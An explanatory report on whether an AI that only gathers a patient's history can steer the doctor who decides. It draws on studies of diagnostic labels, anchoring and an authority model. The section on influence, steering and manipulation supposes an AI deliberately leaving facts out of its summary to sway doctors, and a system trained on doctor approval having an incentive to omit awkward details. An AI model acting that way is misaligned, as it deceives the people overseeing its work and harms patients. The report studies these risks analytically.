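# Can an AI that only gathers information steer the human who decides?

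## What does it mean for an AI to gather information while a human decides?

An information-only AI is a system that may ask questions, collect facts and report them, but may not decide or act. A human reads the report and makes the final decision. Some medical software divides the work this way, as do some proposals for safe AI, including tool AI (software that informs or computes on request and pursues no goals in the world) and the oracle (an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions). The appeal is that a person stays in charge, though how far that is true depends on how the reports affect the person's decisions. In this report, the gatherer is whoever or whatever collects and reports the information, and the decider is the human who makes the final decision and answers for it.

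For example, a patient with known heart failure might arrive at an emergency department short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, so a flare-up is the obvious explanation. A blood clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism) can cause the same symptom, can be fatal and needs different treatment. An AI takes the patient's history by asking about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and circumstances. A doctor then reads the history, forms a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the complaint) and decides whether to test for a clot.

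### What the gatherer chooses before the doctor sees anything

By the time the doctor opens the file, the AI has made at least six choices:

- Which questions to ask. "Do you sleep propped up on pillows?" looks for heart failure, while "Have you spent several days in bed lately?" looks for a clot.
- When to stop. An interview that ends as soon as the answers fit heart failure may never reach the days in bed.
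- What to record. A patient who says "it came on suddenly, I think" may end up in the file as "sudden onset", or with no mention of onset at all.
- What to put first: the old diagnosis or the new symptom.
- How to word it. "Worsening breathlessness in known heart failure" and "new breathlessness, cause unclear" can describe the same person.
- Whether to name a likely cause.

When people pass information on, they often drop signs of uncertainty such as "I think". *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) reports online experiments in which participants listened to economic forecasts and relayed them by voice message. The messages lost far more information about a claim's reliability than about the claim itself. The experiments covered only people relaying economic forecasts, so an AI summariser may do better or worse.

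A standard scoring sheet shows how much can depend on a single choice. *Venous thromboembolism*, a guideline summary from NICE, England's clinical standards body, sets out the Wells score, which doctors can use when they suspect a clot in the lung. Three items add 1.5 points each: more than three days of immobility or surgery in the previous four weeks, an earlier clot, and a heart rate above 100. Coughing up blood and cancer add 1 point each. Signs of a clot in the leg add 3, as does the doctor's own judgement that any alternative diagnosis is less likely than a clot. A patient who scores above 4 should go straight to a scan. If the score is 4 or below, the doctor orders a blood test first and scans only if it comes back positive.

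Suppose the breathless patient has spent four days in bed and has none of the other listed features, and that the doctor, working from a neutral account, thinks a clot is the likelier cause. The score is 1.5 + 3 = 4.5, which means an immediate scan. If the AI never asks about bed rest, the score drops to 3. If it does ask, but also names heart failure as the likely cause and the doctor agrees, the score is 1.5. Either way, the patient now gets the blood test first. That may be good care, since a negative blood test at a low score lets the doctor turn to other diagnoses. The larger risk is that, after reading a report in which heart failure looks settled, the doctor may never suspect a clot and so never start the flowchart. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, a 2026 review, lists the 3-point judgement as a limitation of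 the score because two doctors may judge the same patient differently.

Researchers who study medical reasoning have named three ways that the order, wording and labelling of information can influence a reader. A framing effect occurs when presenting the same facts differently changes someone's judgement. Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early piece of information. Diagnostic momentum occurs when people treat a suggested diagnosis as more certain as it passes from one person to the next.

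*Cognitive Errors and Risks Associated with Provider Handoffs* (Frye, Adewale et al., 2018) describes a case of momentum, in which each doctor worked from what the last had written. A 23-year-old woman with no earlier history of migraine kept returning to an emergency department with headaches. Brain scans found nothing, the headaches eased with medication, and doctors kept the label "migraines". At a change of shift, one doctor handed her over as "a migraine, medicated, discharge pending improvement". The next doctor found her drowsy and at first put it down to the drugs. Hours later, a new scan revealed a sinus infection that had eroded through bone towards the brain. The migraine label had been reasonable when doctors first applied it, and one case cannot show how often this happens.

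### Three grades of "information-only"

The phrase "it only gathers information" covers arrangements that leave very different amounts to the machine.

| Grade | What the doctor receives | What the AI has chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The questions and the patient's answers, word for word | What to ask, how to phrase it, when to stop |
| Summary | A shortened account of the interview | All of the above, plus what to record, what to put first and how to word it |
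| Suggestion | A summary and a proposed conclusion | All of the above, plus which cause to name |

Even at the transcript grade, the AI can still influence the decision a good deal, because the transcript leaves out answers to questions that weren't asked. Making a suggestion is still different in kind. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) distinguishes AI that finds existing information from AI that generates new information, such as a prediction of how likely an outcome is. The patient's days in bed were already a fact when the AI asked about them, but the AI adds new information when it suggests "probably heart failure."

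Real systems often make suggestions even when their descriptions stress gathering information. In one trial, AMIE, a Google research system, took patients' histories under a rule against giving them medical advice, but it also drafted a diagnosis and a plan for the supervising doctor. Official vocabulary makes it easy to blur gathering and suggesting. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, discusses software that gives a clinician a differential diagnosis, or a single diagnosis where the alternatives are highly improbable. The guidance classes this output as support for clinical reasoning that the clinician should review, revise and finalise. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software if it meets the other conditions.

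British regulators have changed their position on which AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and write it up, count as medical devices. In April 2025, according to the trade site PharmiWeb, NHS England guidance classed scribes that summarise as medical devices. Under newer guidance, National Health Executive reports, a scribe that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or recommends codes for a clinician to review is not a medical device. One intended to support diagnosis or treatment still is, as NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* confirms. The newer guidance treats summarising as clerical work, although summarising involves choosing what to record, what to put first and how to word it.

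### Influence, steering and manipulation

Influence is any effect the AI's work has on the human's decision, good or bad, intended or not. Steering is influence that systematically favours one outcome, whether or not the AI aims for it. Manipulation is steering in which the AI aims for an outcome and bypasses the human's judgement to get it.

Suppose the AI asks every breathless patient about bed rest and reports the answers faithfully. Some patients get a scan sooner because they said yes, and others avoid one because they said no. The AI influences these decisions without steering them, because the facts determine which way its reports change each decision.

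Suppose the AI has learned from old records in which breathlessness in heart-failure patients usually turned out to be heart failure, so it puts heart failure at the top of every summary. Doctors then order fewer tests for clots overall. Nobody wanted fewer tests and the system has no such objective, but its one-sided reports steer the doctors without manipulating them. An AI that a hospital has openly instructed to argue against unnecessary scans also steers without manipulating, provided it lays out its reasons and all the facts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call this second kind of influence rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny.

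An AI manipulates the doctor if it leaves the patient's days in bed out of its summary because doctors who read about bed rest tend to order scans. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its process, deliberately bypassing a person's capacity to reason, and they distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If an AI hid reassuring findings to get a scan for a patient who did have a clot, it would cause harm in the process but not in the outcome.

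The difficult part of the definition is whether an AI "aims" at anything. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort existing notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to behave in some way if the behaviour earns it more reward in training. If developers reward a history-taking AI whenever doctors accept its report without edits, it has an incentive to leave out awkward details, even though no designer asked for that. An incentive does not prove that the system acts on it. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective, and they stress that this does not imply the system has a mind. They also found no agreed way to test for intent. Steering is easier to detect, because an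 observer can count decisions without determining what the system was aiming at.

A report that could never change the doctor's decision would be useless, and a good report on the breathless patient should change what happens next, so influence alone is not a fault. Incompleteness isn't necessarily a fault either. Villiger argues that a rational person stops searching once the expected gain from looking further no longer justifies the effort, so relying on an AI's partial selection can be reasonable. This argument assumes that the AI is unbiased and that its user can roughly judge its accuracy. Both assumptions may fail in an emergency department.

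Judging whether an AI steers someone also requires a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues point out that treating every change in a person as harm is a poor baseline, since people change anyway, often for the better. Human gatherers aren't a neutral baseline either, because a nurse, a junior doctor, and a senior doctor who takes the history alone all make the same six choices. One difference is that nurses vary, so their habits partly cancel out across a hospital, while a single AI system may repeat the same bias with every patient.

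### Why medicine is a useful test

Medicine separated gathering information from making decisions long before AI. Triage nurses question patients whom doctors will treat, and family doctors write referral letters that specialists act on. Researchers can therefore study many people in both roles in ordinary practice. In medicine, unlike in many other fields, they can also often find out later whether a decision was right. A manager who rejects a job applicant because of a poor summary rarely learns how the applicant would have done, but a missed clot in the lung usually becomes apparent.

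*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) used both features to study a real version of the breathless-patient case. It examined 108,019 visits to US veterans' emergency departments by heart-failure patients who were short of breath. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse entered a reason for the visit, which usually did not mention heart failure. After adjustment for differences between the patients, doctors tested for a clot in 8.8% of visits where the entry mentioned heart failure and in 13.4% where it did not.

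That gap in testing proves little on its own, because the nurses might have been picking out patients who really were less likely to have a clot. But within 30 days doctors had diagnosed clots in 1.2% of the first group and 1.1% of the second, a difference well within chance, which counts against that explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the nurses did not assign the labels at random, and some patients may have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart was to blame. It also assumes that a clot keeps causing breathlessness until someone finds it. Still, without the 30-day figures nobody could tell whether less testing reflected better or worse judgement.

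### Who holds the power

People have two opposite intuitions about who holds power in this arrangement. One is that the person who signs off on the decision does. The doctor can question the patient again, examine the legs for swelling, or ignore the summary and order the scan, and the doctor is responsible for a missed clot. US regulation relies on this view. Under FDA guidance, software can avoid regulation as a device only if clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

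On the other view, power lies with whoever prepares the file, because the decider chooses from what it contains. *The Industrial Purchasing Decision as a Political Process* (1975) examined four decisions to buy computers at one large English organisation between 1957 and 1968, in bidding for a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million. Gatekeepers inside the firm were able to shape the outcome in line with their own position in its politics. A single firm is weak evidence, but most people who have worked in a large organisation will recognise the pattern.

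*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) combines both views in one model. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, and does so when she knows enough to see that a different option suits her better. When she is poorly informed, she rightly approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because her own guess would probably be worse. This happens more often under overload and urgency, which are both common in emergency departments.

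In the model the superior learns the facts for herself with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns them with probability *e*. The superior's favourite option is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* measures how well their interests match. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she can expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*.

The subordinate's choice goes through with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. In an invented example, a doctor can work out one case in five alone (*E* = 0.2), and the gatherer can work out nine in ten (*e* = 0.9). The gatherer's proposal then settles 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, although the doctor signs off on all of them. The doctor still obtains about 88% of the best possible result if *α* is 0.95, but 56% if *α* is 0.5.

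Unlike the subordinate in the model, an AI may have no interests of its own, but the arithmetic requires only that the option it puts forward sometimes differs from the one a fully informed doctor would choose. In the model's terms, the two intuitions differ mainly over *E*, the chance that the doctor knows enough to overrule the AI. That chance depends partly on the AI, because a doctor can re-examine whatever looks doubtful in the file but has no particular reason to ask about four days in bed that are missing from it.

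## How does an early label on a case change what a doctor does?

A label is a short statement of what is probably wrong with a patient, such as "heart failure" in a triage note or "appendicitis?" in a referral letter. The person who writes it has often seen the patient only briefly, and the doctor who reads it is free to disagree. Hospital records and some experiments suggest that labels change which tests doctors order and which diagnosis they settle on. Other experiments have found little or no effect, so labels may matter only in some situations.

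### From a few words to a decision

If the breathless patient's triage note reads "short of breath, heart failure", the doctor starts with heart failure as the leading explanation. The doctor then asks about swollen ankles and missed tablets, and has less reason to ask about days spent in bed. Based on the answers, the doctor may order BNP, a blood test for a flare-up of heart failure, and leave out D-dimer, the blood test for clots.

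Expectations also affect how the doctor reads the results. A racing heart can accompany either condition, but it looks like another sign of heart failure to a doctor who already suspects it. Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, gives a similar example in *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (2002). If a patient mentions skipping their diuretics (water tablets taken for heart failure), the doctor becomes more likely to find evidence of heart failure.

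None of these steps is foolish, but the doctor looked for signs of heart failure, found some, and never looked for signs of a clot. The evidence now seems to support the label independently, even though the label guided the search. The doctor then writes "heart failure" in the record, and the next reader sees a doctor's diagnosis rather than a label from a triage note.

### Diagnostic momentum

The term diagnostic momentum goes back to Croskerry's work on cognitive errors. His 2002 paper lists 30 biases and mental shortcuts that can mislead emergency doctors, including "diagnosis momentum". Croskerry writes that it typically starts with someone's opinion, not necessarily a medical one, about what is causing the symptoms. For example, a relative suggests a cause to the patient, who repeats it to a paramedic, who tells a nurse, who tells the doctor. By then it may look almost certain, although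 nobody has checked it.

Croskerry distinguishes diagnosis momentum from premature closure, in which a doctor accepts a diagnosis before verifying it. Momentum can involve several people, including the patient, and whoever accepts the label also accepts someone else's reasoning. Patients may be harmed before they see a doctor, because they can lose time treating themselves for the wrong condition. Croskerry advises doctors to review the evidence whenever a patient arrives with a diagnosis, especially at a change of shift. He does not measure how common diagnosis momentum is.

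A label can start to sound more certain without any new evidence. One way this happens is that people leave out the doubt when they pass it on, as they did with forecasts in a study by Graeber, Noy and Roth. "Maybe it's her heart" could become "heart failure" in the same way.

A doctor can also count the same opinion more than once. In an invented example, the doctor starts with even odds of heart failure, and the patient's own opinion that it is heart failure justifies doubling them, to 2 to 1 (67%). The paramedic and the nurse also wrote "heart failure", but only because the patient said so. A doctor who takes these for three separate opinions doubles the odds three times, to 8 to 1 (89%). That would be correct if the paramedic and the nurse had each reached the conclusion independently, but the record often doesn't show whether they did.

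The same thing can happen within one patient's history. Croskerry imagines a patient diagnosed with migraine on six visits in a year. Migraine is probably the cause on the seventh visit too, but people with migraine can also have a brain haemorrhage. And if the first diagnosis was wrong, later ones that relied on it are not further evidence of migraine.

### Heart failure in the triage note

Ly and colleagues ran the largest test of whether labels matter in practice, a study of US veterans with heart failure who made emergency visits for shortness of breath. It covered 108,019 visits to 104 facilities between 2011 and 2018. In 4.1% of visits (about 4,400), the triage nurse's entry mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure) instead of "SOB".

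| Outcome, adjusted for differences between patients | Entry mentioned heart failure | Entry did not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Doctor ordered BNP | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Doctor diagnosed a clot in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Doctor diagnosed a clot within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

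When the entry mentioned heart failure, doctors looked for heart failure more often and for clots less often. When they did test for a clot, they did so 15.5 minutes later on average. The comparison is in effect between visits to the same doctor, so differences in caution between doctors do not explain the gap.

Differences between patients might explain the result. Labeled patients had lived with heart failure for longer, had more recent hospital stays for it and had fewer known risk factors for clots. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences, including four of the seven items in the Wells score, and found a similar result in a smaller sample of closely matched patients.

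The 30-day figures are better evidence. If lower risk justified testing the labelled patients about a third less often, their rate of clots should also have been about a third lower than the other group's, a difference of about 0.4 percentage points. Their rate was an estimated 0.06 points higher, and the 95% confidence interval extended only to 0.23 points lower.

Some confounders remain. The records did not show whether patients were coughing up blood, had signs of a clot in the leg or had swelling in both legs. A nurse might also have known that a patient kept having flare-ups. Patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that they thought their heart was the problem, which Ly and colleagues call patient cueing. This matters most for judging how much power the gatherer has, because if the doctor was responding to the patient and not the note, rewording the note would have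 changed nothing.

The effect on diagnosis was also small in absolute terms. Before adjustment, doctors found a clot during the visit in roughly two of the 4,400 labelled cases. At the other group's rate, they would have found about eleven. Even without the label, doctors found only about one in five of the clots that were diagnosed within 30 days. Most of the delay therefore had other causes, and Ly and colleagues expect the label's overall contribution to be small. They do not know whether the later diagnoses harmed anyone.

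### A wrong diagnosis over the telephone

A randomised experiment can rule out differences between patients. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (2021), Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues tested 156 fourth-year medical students in Switzerland, one at a time. Each student examined a mannequin that breathed and had a pulse, while an experienced doctor spoke the patient's part through a loudspeaker. The patient was a 49-year-old man having a heart attack, with a pressing pain behind the breastbone that spread to his left elbow and neck.

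When a student asked the patient why he had come, he said he had phoned his family doctor, who told him to go to hospital urgently. In one version of the script the family doctor had called it a medical emergency, in another a heart attack, and in the third a clot in the lung. The three versions were otherwise identical.

When the family doctor gave no diagnosis, 92% of students recognised the heart attack, and 94% did when the doctor gave the correct one. Of the students given the wrong diagnosis, only 27% recognised the heart attack and 60% concluded that the patient had a clot, even though this group had five minutes for the assessment and the others had four. Ordering a full electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, would probably have prevented harm from a wrong diagnosis. But only 54% of the students given the wrong diagnosis either recognised the heart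 attack or ordered a full ECG, compared with 98% of those given no diagnosis.

Meyer and colleagues then repeated the test with 44 hospital doctors. Of those given no label, 95% made the right diagnosis, compared with 65% of those given the wrong label. About a quarter of the doctors given the wrong label diagnosed a clot. But 21 of the 23 in that group either made the right diagnosis or ordered the ECG, so this routine test would probably have caught most of their mistakes. The researchers stopped this part early, after a planned interim analysis. Stopping early left a small sample and tends to exaggerate effects.

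A label did not consistently reduce the number of questions people asked. Students asked a median of seven questions with no label, seven with the wrong label and five with the correct one. The wrong-label group had an extra minute, so it asked fewer questions per minute than the no-label group, 1.4 against 1.8. Doctors asked about as many questions with the wrong label (11) as without it (10).

Tests and treatment changed more. Among the students, 42% of those with the wrong label requested a D-dimer test, compared with none of those with no label, and 2% gave aspirin, compared with 17%. Among the doctors, 21% of those with the wrong label gave nitroglycerine, a standard drug for heart pain, compared with 76% of the others.

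Few participants tested the label itself. The median student with the wrong label asked one question about the symptoms or risk factors of a clot, and the median doctor asked three. The scripted answers all counted against a clot, since the patient had no cough, no swollen leg and no recent travel. Participants who asked whether the pain spread were more likely to get the diagnosis right. Yet students who had listed spreading pain in an earlier questionnaire were no more likely to ask about it, so the errors did not come from a simple lack of knowledge.

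### Experiments that found less

*Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with medical interns in the Netherlands. Each intern read six fictional referral letters: two with no suggested diagnosis, two with a correct suggestion and two with a plausible but wrong one. The analysis covered 39 interns. Their average accuracy was 46% with no suggestion, 57% with a correct one and 51% with a wrong one. Chance could easily explain these differences. Confidence and time taken did not change significantly either.

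The suggestions did shorten the differential diagnosis. Interns listed 1.85 alternatives on average when the letter suggested nothing, 1.52 after a correct suggestion and 1.42 after a wrong one. Staal and colleagues could not tell whether the interns with shorter lists had missed something or had sensibly ruled things out. They point out that a doctor can return to a listed diagnosis more easily if the illness takes an unexpected turn.

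In a South African trial, *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan (2025) asked 34 doctors with a diploma in anaesthesia to take over a simulated patient in the operating theatre who was already unconscious and on a ventilator. Half of the doctors received a written handover describing the patient as previously healthy, and the other half received one describing a poorly controlled asthmatic. Two minutes in, the patient's oxygen level began to fall because a plug of mucus had blocked the breathing tube. Severe narrowing of the airways, as in asthma, can produce similar signs.

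The median time to the correct diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups. That was the longest time possible, because the simulation ended at six minutes, 240 seconds after the oxygen began to fall. This left little room to measure any delay caused by the misleading handover. Only 13 of the 34 doctors took the step that would have saved the patient, seven with the neutral handover and six with the asthma one.

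Two other results in the trial suggested an effect, but chance could explain both. Twelve of the 17 doctors with the neutral handover considered the correct diagnosis at some point, compared with nine of the 17 who read about asthma. The asthma group also took about twice as long to try suction down the tube. Ferreira and colleagues note that data collection lasted more than a year and a half, so participants could have heard about the scenario from colleagues.

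A small study in Philadelphia did find an effect from changing only the emphasis. Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, sent written cases to emergency physicians, 39 of whom completed the one about a lung clot. That case had two versions with the same facts. One opened with the classic clues in textbook language, such as "hemoptysis" and "tachycardia". The other scattered them through the text in plainer terms, such as "blood-tinged sputum" and "heart rate of 110 bpm".

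The wording affected whether physicians included a clot among their three most likely diagnoses. Among the 32 who did, those who read the textbook version were much more likely to put it first (odds ratio 13.6), though the size of the effect is very uncertain (confidence interval 2.2 to 85.9). Ranking a clot first matters in practice because that judgement adds three points to the Wells score. The emphasis helped in this case because it pointed towards the diagnosis the case was written to suggest.

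### Why the results disagree

Small samples account for some of the disagreement. By a rough calculation, the results of Staal and colleagues are compatible with a wrong suggestion lowering accuracy by about ten percentage points, but not with a drop anywhere near as large as the one among the Swiss students. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 72 junior hospital doctors read cases with or without a conspicuous but misleading clue. For instance, a patient with stomach cancer might also take painkillers that can cause ulcers and have a father who had an ulcer. A fall of ten to fifteen points would match the result of that experiment.

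| Who decided | How they got the facts | Success with nothing misleading | Success with a misleading label or clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Meyer and colleagues) | By asking and examining | 92% | 27% |
| Doctors (Meyer and colleagues) | By asking and examining | 95% | 65% |
| Junior doctors (Schmidt and colleagues) | From a complete written case | 54% | 39% with the clue at the start, 44% at the end |
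| Interns (Staal and colleagues) | From a complete written letter | 46% | 51% |
| Anaesthesia doctors (Ferreira and colleagues) | By examining and acting | 71% considered the right cause | 53% considered it |

Staal and colleagues suggest that inexperience protected their interns. Beginners have seen too few patients to rely on recognising patterns, so they may reason through each case and notice what doesn't fit. But in the Swiss study, students were misled far more often than doctors. Among those doctors, years of practice made no clear difference, and Monick and Zhang found none either. Experience may still matter, but these studies disagree on whether it helps or hurts.

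The difficulty of the case is a more convincing explanation. A wrong label can do the most damage when the doctor would otherwise have been right. Nearly everyone in the Swiss trial could recognise the heart attack unaided, so a wrong label could lower their accuracy a lot. The Dutch interns were wrong about half the time anyway, and most of the South African doctors failed to save the patient whatever information the handover contained.

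It probably also matters whether the person deciding still has to find the facts. The Dutch interns had a full letter in front of them, so a wrong suggestion could not keep a symptom from them, whereas the Swiss participants learned only what they asked about. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study, makes the related point that doctors are more likely to favour evidence for their first idea when information arrives piece by piece, as it usually does in practice. But a complete file does not fully protect against a wrong suggestion, since the junior doctors in the table had one and were still misled.

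The same written cases misled ChatGPT 4.0, whose accuracy fell from 58% to 25% when the clue came at the start. Current models are far more capable, so these figures are weak evidence of how they would perform. But an AI that gathers information from old records could in principle pick up a label and pass it on.

How well the label fits the patient may matter too. Chest pain and breathlessness are common in people with a lung clot, and the Swiss patient's label came from his own doctor. In South Africa the asthma history added little, because eight of the 17 doctors who weren't told about it also concluded that the patient had narrowed airways.

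The evidence on time pressure is weaker. In the Philadelphia study, a 62-second limit did not clearly change whether physicians listed a clot, but it made those who listed one more likely to put it first. The sample was too small to show whether hurried doctors are more easily swayed by framing.

Research on real emergencies does not settle how an early label affects what a doctor does. In *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, Awanzo and Thompson (2025) screened 500 articles and found 16 on cognitive bias in critical care, nine of them original research. Only three studies reported on anchoring: an interview study, a qualitative study of end-of-life decisions and a registry study of patients who later needed intensive care.

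### Anchoring or confirmation bias?

Researchers also disagree about what these experiments measure. Martínez and Martínez (2026) argue in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* that researchers using written cases often confuse anchoring with confirmation bias. Anchoring, in its original sense, means adjusting too little from a starting point, even an arbitrary one such as a random number. Confirmation bias means searching for evidence that supports a hypothesis, reading ambiguous findings in its favour and discounting what contradicts it. The label "heart failure" is a meaningful hypothesis, so a doctor who sticks with it may be showing either bias or both.

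Martínez and Martínez criticize an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues in which patients suggested a serious diagnosis to their doctors. They accept that the suggestions influenced the doctors, but object that nobody recorded what the doctors suspected beforehand, so the experiment cannot show how the influence worked. They propose comparing a meaningful suggestion with an irrelevant remark, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and asking some doctors for their own ideas before the suggestion or remark and others afterwards. They also recommend tracking which questions and tests doctors choose.

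By that standard, Ly and colleagues may be wrong to call the finding of the veterans study anchoring. Doctors ordered more tests for heart failure and fewer for clots, which is the kind of one-sided search that Martínez and Martínez would attribute to confirmation bias. But a test order only shows which disease someone had in mind, not whether they were open to being wrong. A negative D-dimer result counts against a clot, so a student who ordered the test after hearing "clot" may have been trying to check the label.

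How a label works matters more for deciding what to change than for detecting steering, which only requires comparing decisions with and without the label. If labels mainly redirect the doctor's search for information, a gatherer that has already asked a full set of questions should limit the damage. If they mainly set the doctor's starting point, the doctor could have every relevant fact and still give the label too much weight.

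### When following the label is reasonable

Many labels are correct, and a correct one can save the doctor effort or suggest a diagnosis they would have missed. In the Swiss trial, students with the correct label asked fewer questions than the others and were just as accurate. One of the Dutch letters described a twisted ovary, which is easy to mistake for appendicitis. Two of 12 interns diagnosed it without help, compared with six of 12 when the letter suggested it.

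These results allow a rough estimate of how reliable a label must be before it improves accuracy on average. For the Swiss students, a correct label raised accuracy from 92% to 94%, while a wrong one cut it to 27%, so labels would have to be right about 97% of the time to break even. For the twisted ovary case, accuracy was 17% with no suggestion, 50% with the correct one and 13% with the wrong one, so suggestions would have to be right only about 11% of the time. This second estimate rests on a dozen or so interns in each group and could easily be wrong. The contrast still suggests that labels help most in cases the doctor would struggle with alone and do the most harm in cases the doctor would otherwise get right.

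Some scholars see mental shortcuts as practical ways to handle complicated cases, according to *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors* (Surry, Torre and colleagues, 2018). They attribute the link between shortcuts and error largely to hindsight and badly designed experiments. An experiment that gives half its participants a wrong label can show what a wrong label can do, but not how often labels mislead doctors in ordinary work, where most labels may be right. Croskerry also considers mental shortcuts well suited to a busy emergency department, and says that anchoring on a first impression may often be effective.

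In the veterans study, about 99 in 100 of the breathless patients had no clot, so a doctor who looked no further than heart failure would rarely have missed one. Per 1,000 visits, the label was associated with about 46 fewer patients tested for a clot and one or two fewer clots found that day. Whether fewer tests justify the delayed diagnoses depends on how much harm the delay does, which the study did not measure.

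## How does the choice of questions change a diagnosis?

Doctors usually start with a possible diagnosis in mind, even when a triage note doesn't suggest one. In a 1978 book on medical reasoning, Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka reported that doctors think of one or a few possible diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, connect this finding to the limits of memory. People can keep only a few hypotheses in mind at once, and the first ones can keep them from considering others that are just as plausible.

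The early hypotheses then guide the doctor's questions, just as a label in a triage note does. The answers make one hypothesis seem more likely and another less. The doctor may also think of a new one, and stops asking once one fits well enough.

This is sensible, since a doctor could ask hundreds of questions and may have only ten minutes. But the diagnosis then depends heavily on the doctor's first few ideas. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier study in which GPs (family doctors) thought aloud as they worked through cases. GPs who didn't mention cancer after reading a short description of the patient were less likely to diagnose it at the end. Some of them may have known less about cancer, which would explain why they neither mentioned it early nor diagnosed it later.

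### How much rests on the answers

The best-known figure for the value of a history comes from Hampton's study of 80 new outpatients. The diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history agreed with the final one in 66 of them (82.5%). *Details acquired from medical history and patients' experience of empathy* (Ohm, Vogel and colleagues, 2013) cites another study that put the share at 76%. The share can be much lower for some complaints. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* (Herter, Wagner and colleagues, 2012) cites a study of 243 patients with chest symptoms, in which the history led to the right diagnosis in only 41% and examining the patients did not improve on that.

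Hampton's figure may overstate what the history alone contributed. The referral letter contained another doctor's account of the patient, and the first diagnosis may have influenced which tests came next and, through them, the final diagnosis.

Still, one answer can make a large difference. Herter and colleagues also describe a study of 341 patients who had fainted. Having heart disease was a weak sign that the heart had caused the faint, because more than half of the patients who had fainted for other reasons also had heart disease. But the absence of heart disease ruled out a heart-related cause with 97% accuracy. So if someone has asked about heart disease and the doctor reads that the patient has none, the doctor can largely stop worrying about the heart.

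### Silence in the record

A record may not mention heart disease because nobody asked about it, or because someone asked, heard "no" and didn't write it down. A later reader can't tell which happened and may assume the answer was "no".

When a record doesn't mention something, how strongly that suggests a "no" depends on how often the gatherer asks about it. Suppose 20 of every 100 breathless patients have spent days in bed but mention it only if asked, and the gatherer writes down every "yes" and no "no". If the gatherer always asks, a record that doesn't mention bed rest reliably means there was none. If the gatherer asks only half the patients, 10 records mention bed rest and 90 don't, but 10 of those 90 patients were in bed too. The missing mention then lowers the chance of bed rest from 20% to 11%, while a reader who takes it for a "no" lowers it to zero.

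Ohm and colleagues filmed 30 medical students near graduation in Hamburg. Each student spent ten minutes interviewing each of five actors playing patients. The researchers had listed 123 points across the five cases that mattered for the diagnosis, and the students asked about 56.4% of them on average. They covered current symptoms (61%) better than the rest of the history (52%). A question about bed rest would probably belong to the second group.

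The patients volunteered only another 8.4% of the points, so about 35% never came up, or roughly nine points per patient. Coverage was best for a woman with abdominal pain (71%), a complaint that the medical school taught in two parts of its course, and worst for a woman who had trouble speaking and swallowing (47%). The actors playing the patients also rated the students' empathy, and those ratings were unrelated to how much the students had asked, so a patient may feel listened to even when the history is incomplete.

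The participants were volunteers from one medical school, and experienced doctors might skip points because they know which ones they don't need. The study doesn't show how many of the missing points would have changed a diagnosis. But Ohm and colleagues cite an experiment in which people diagnosed written cases more accurately when they had all the facts than when they had to ask for them.

A GP's notes can leave out more of the patient's history. When Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues had 34 London GPs see actors in a mock surgery, 73.5% of the GPs entered information in their usual record system only at the end of the consultation. By then a GP has normally settled on a diagnosis, and Kostopoulou and colleagues warn that faulty memory or a wish to justify the decision can bias the record towards that diagnosis. Kourtidis and colleagues summarise a later analysis of the notes, which found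 that GPs working without help had mostly recorded observations related to their final diagnosis. They take this as a sign that the GPs had concentrated almost entirely on that diagnosis. That may be right, but notes alone can't show whether a GP didn't ask a question or didn't write down the answer.

### When one person asks and another decides

Having someone else ask the questions doesn't have to make diagnosis worse. At a university hospital in Tübingen, Germany, Herter and colleagues compared two arrangements for 310 emergency patients who were later admitted. Some saw an emergency doctor working alone, while others saw a final-year student, who took the history, examined them and then discussed the case with a supervising doctor and other students. The supervisor could check parts of the history but did not repeat all of it.

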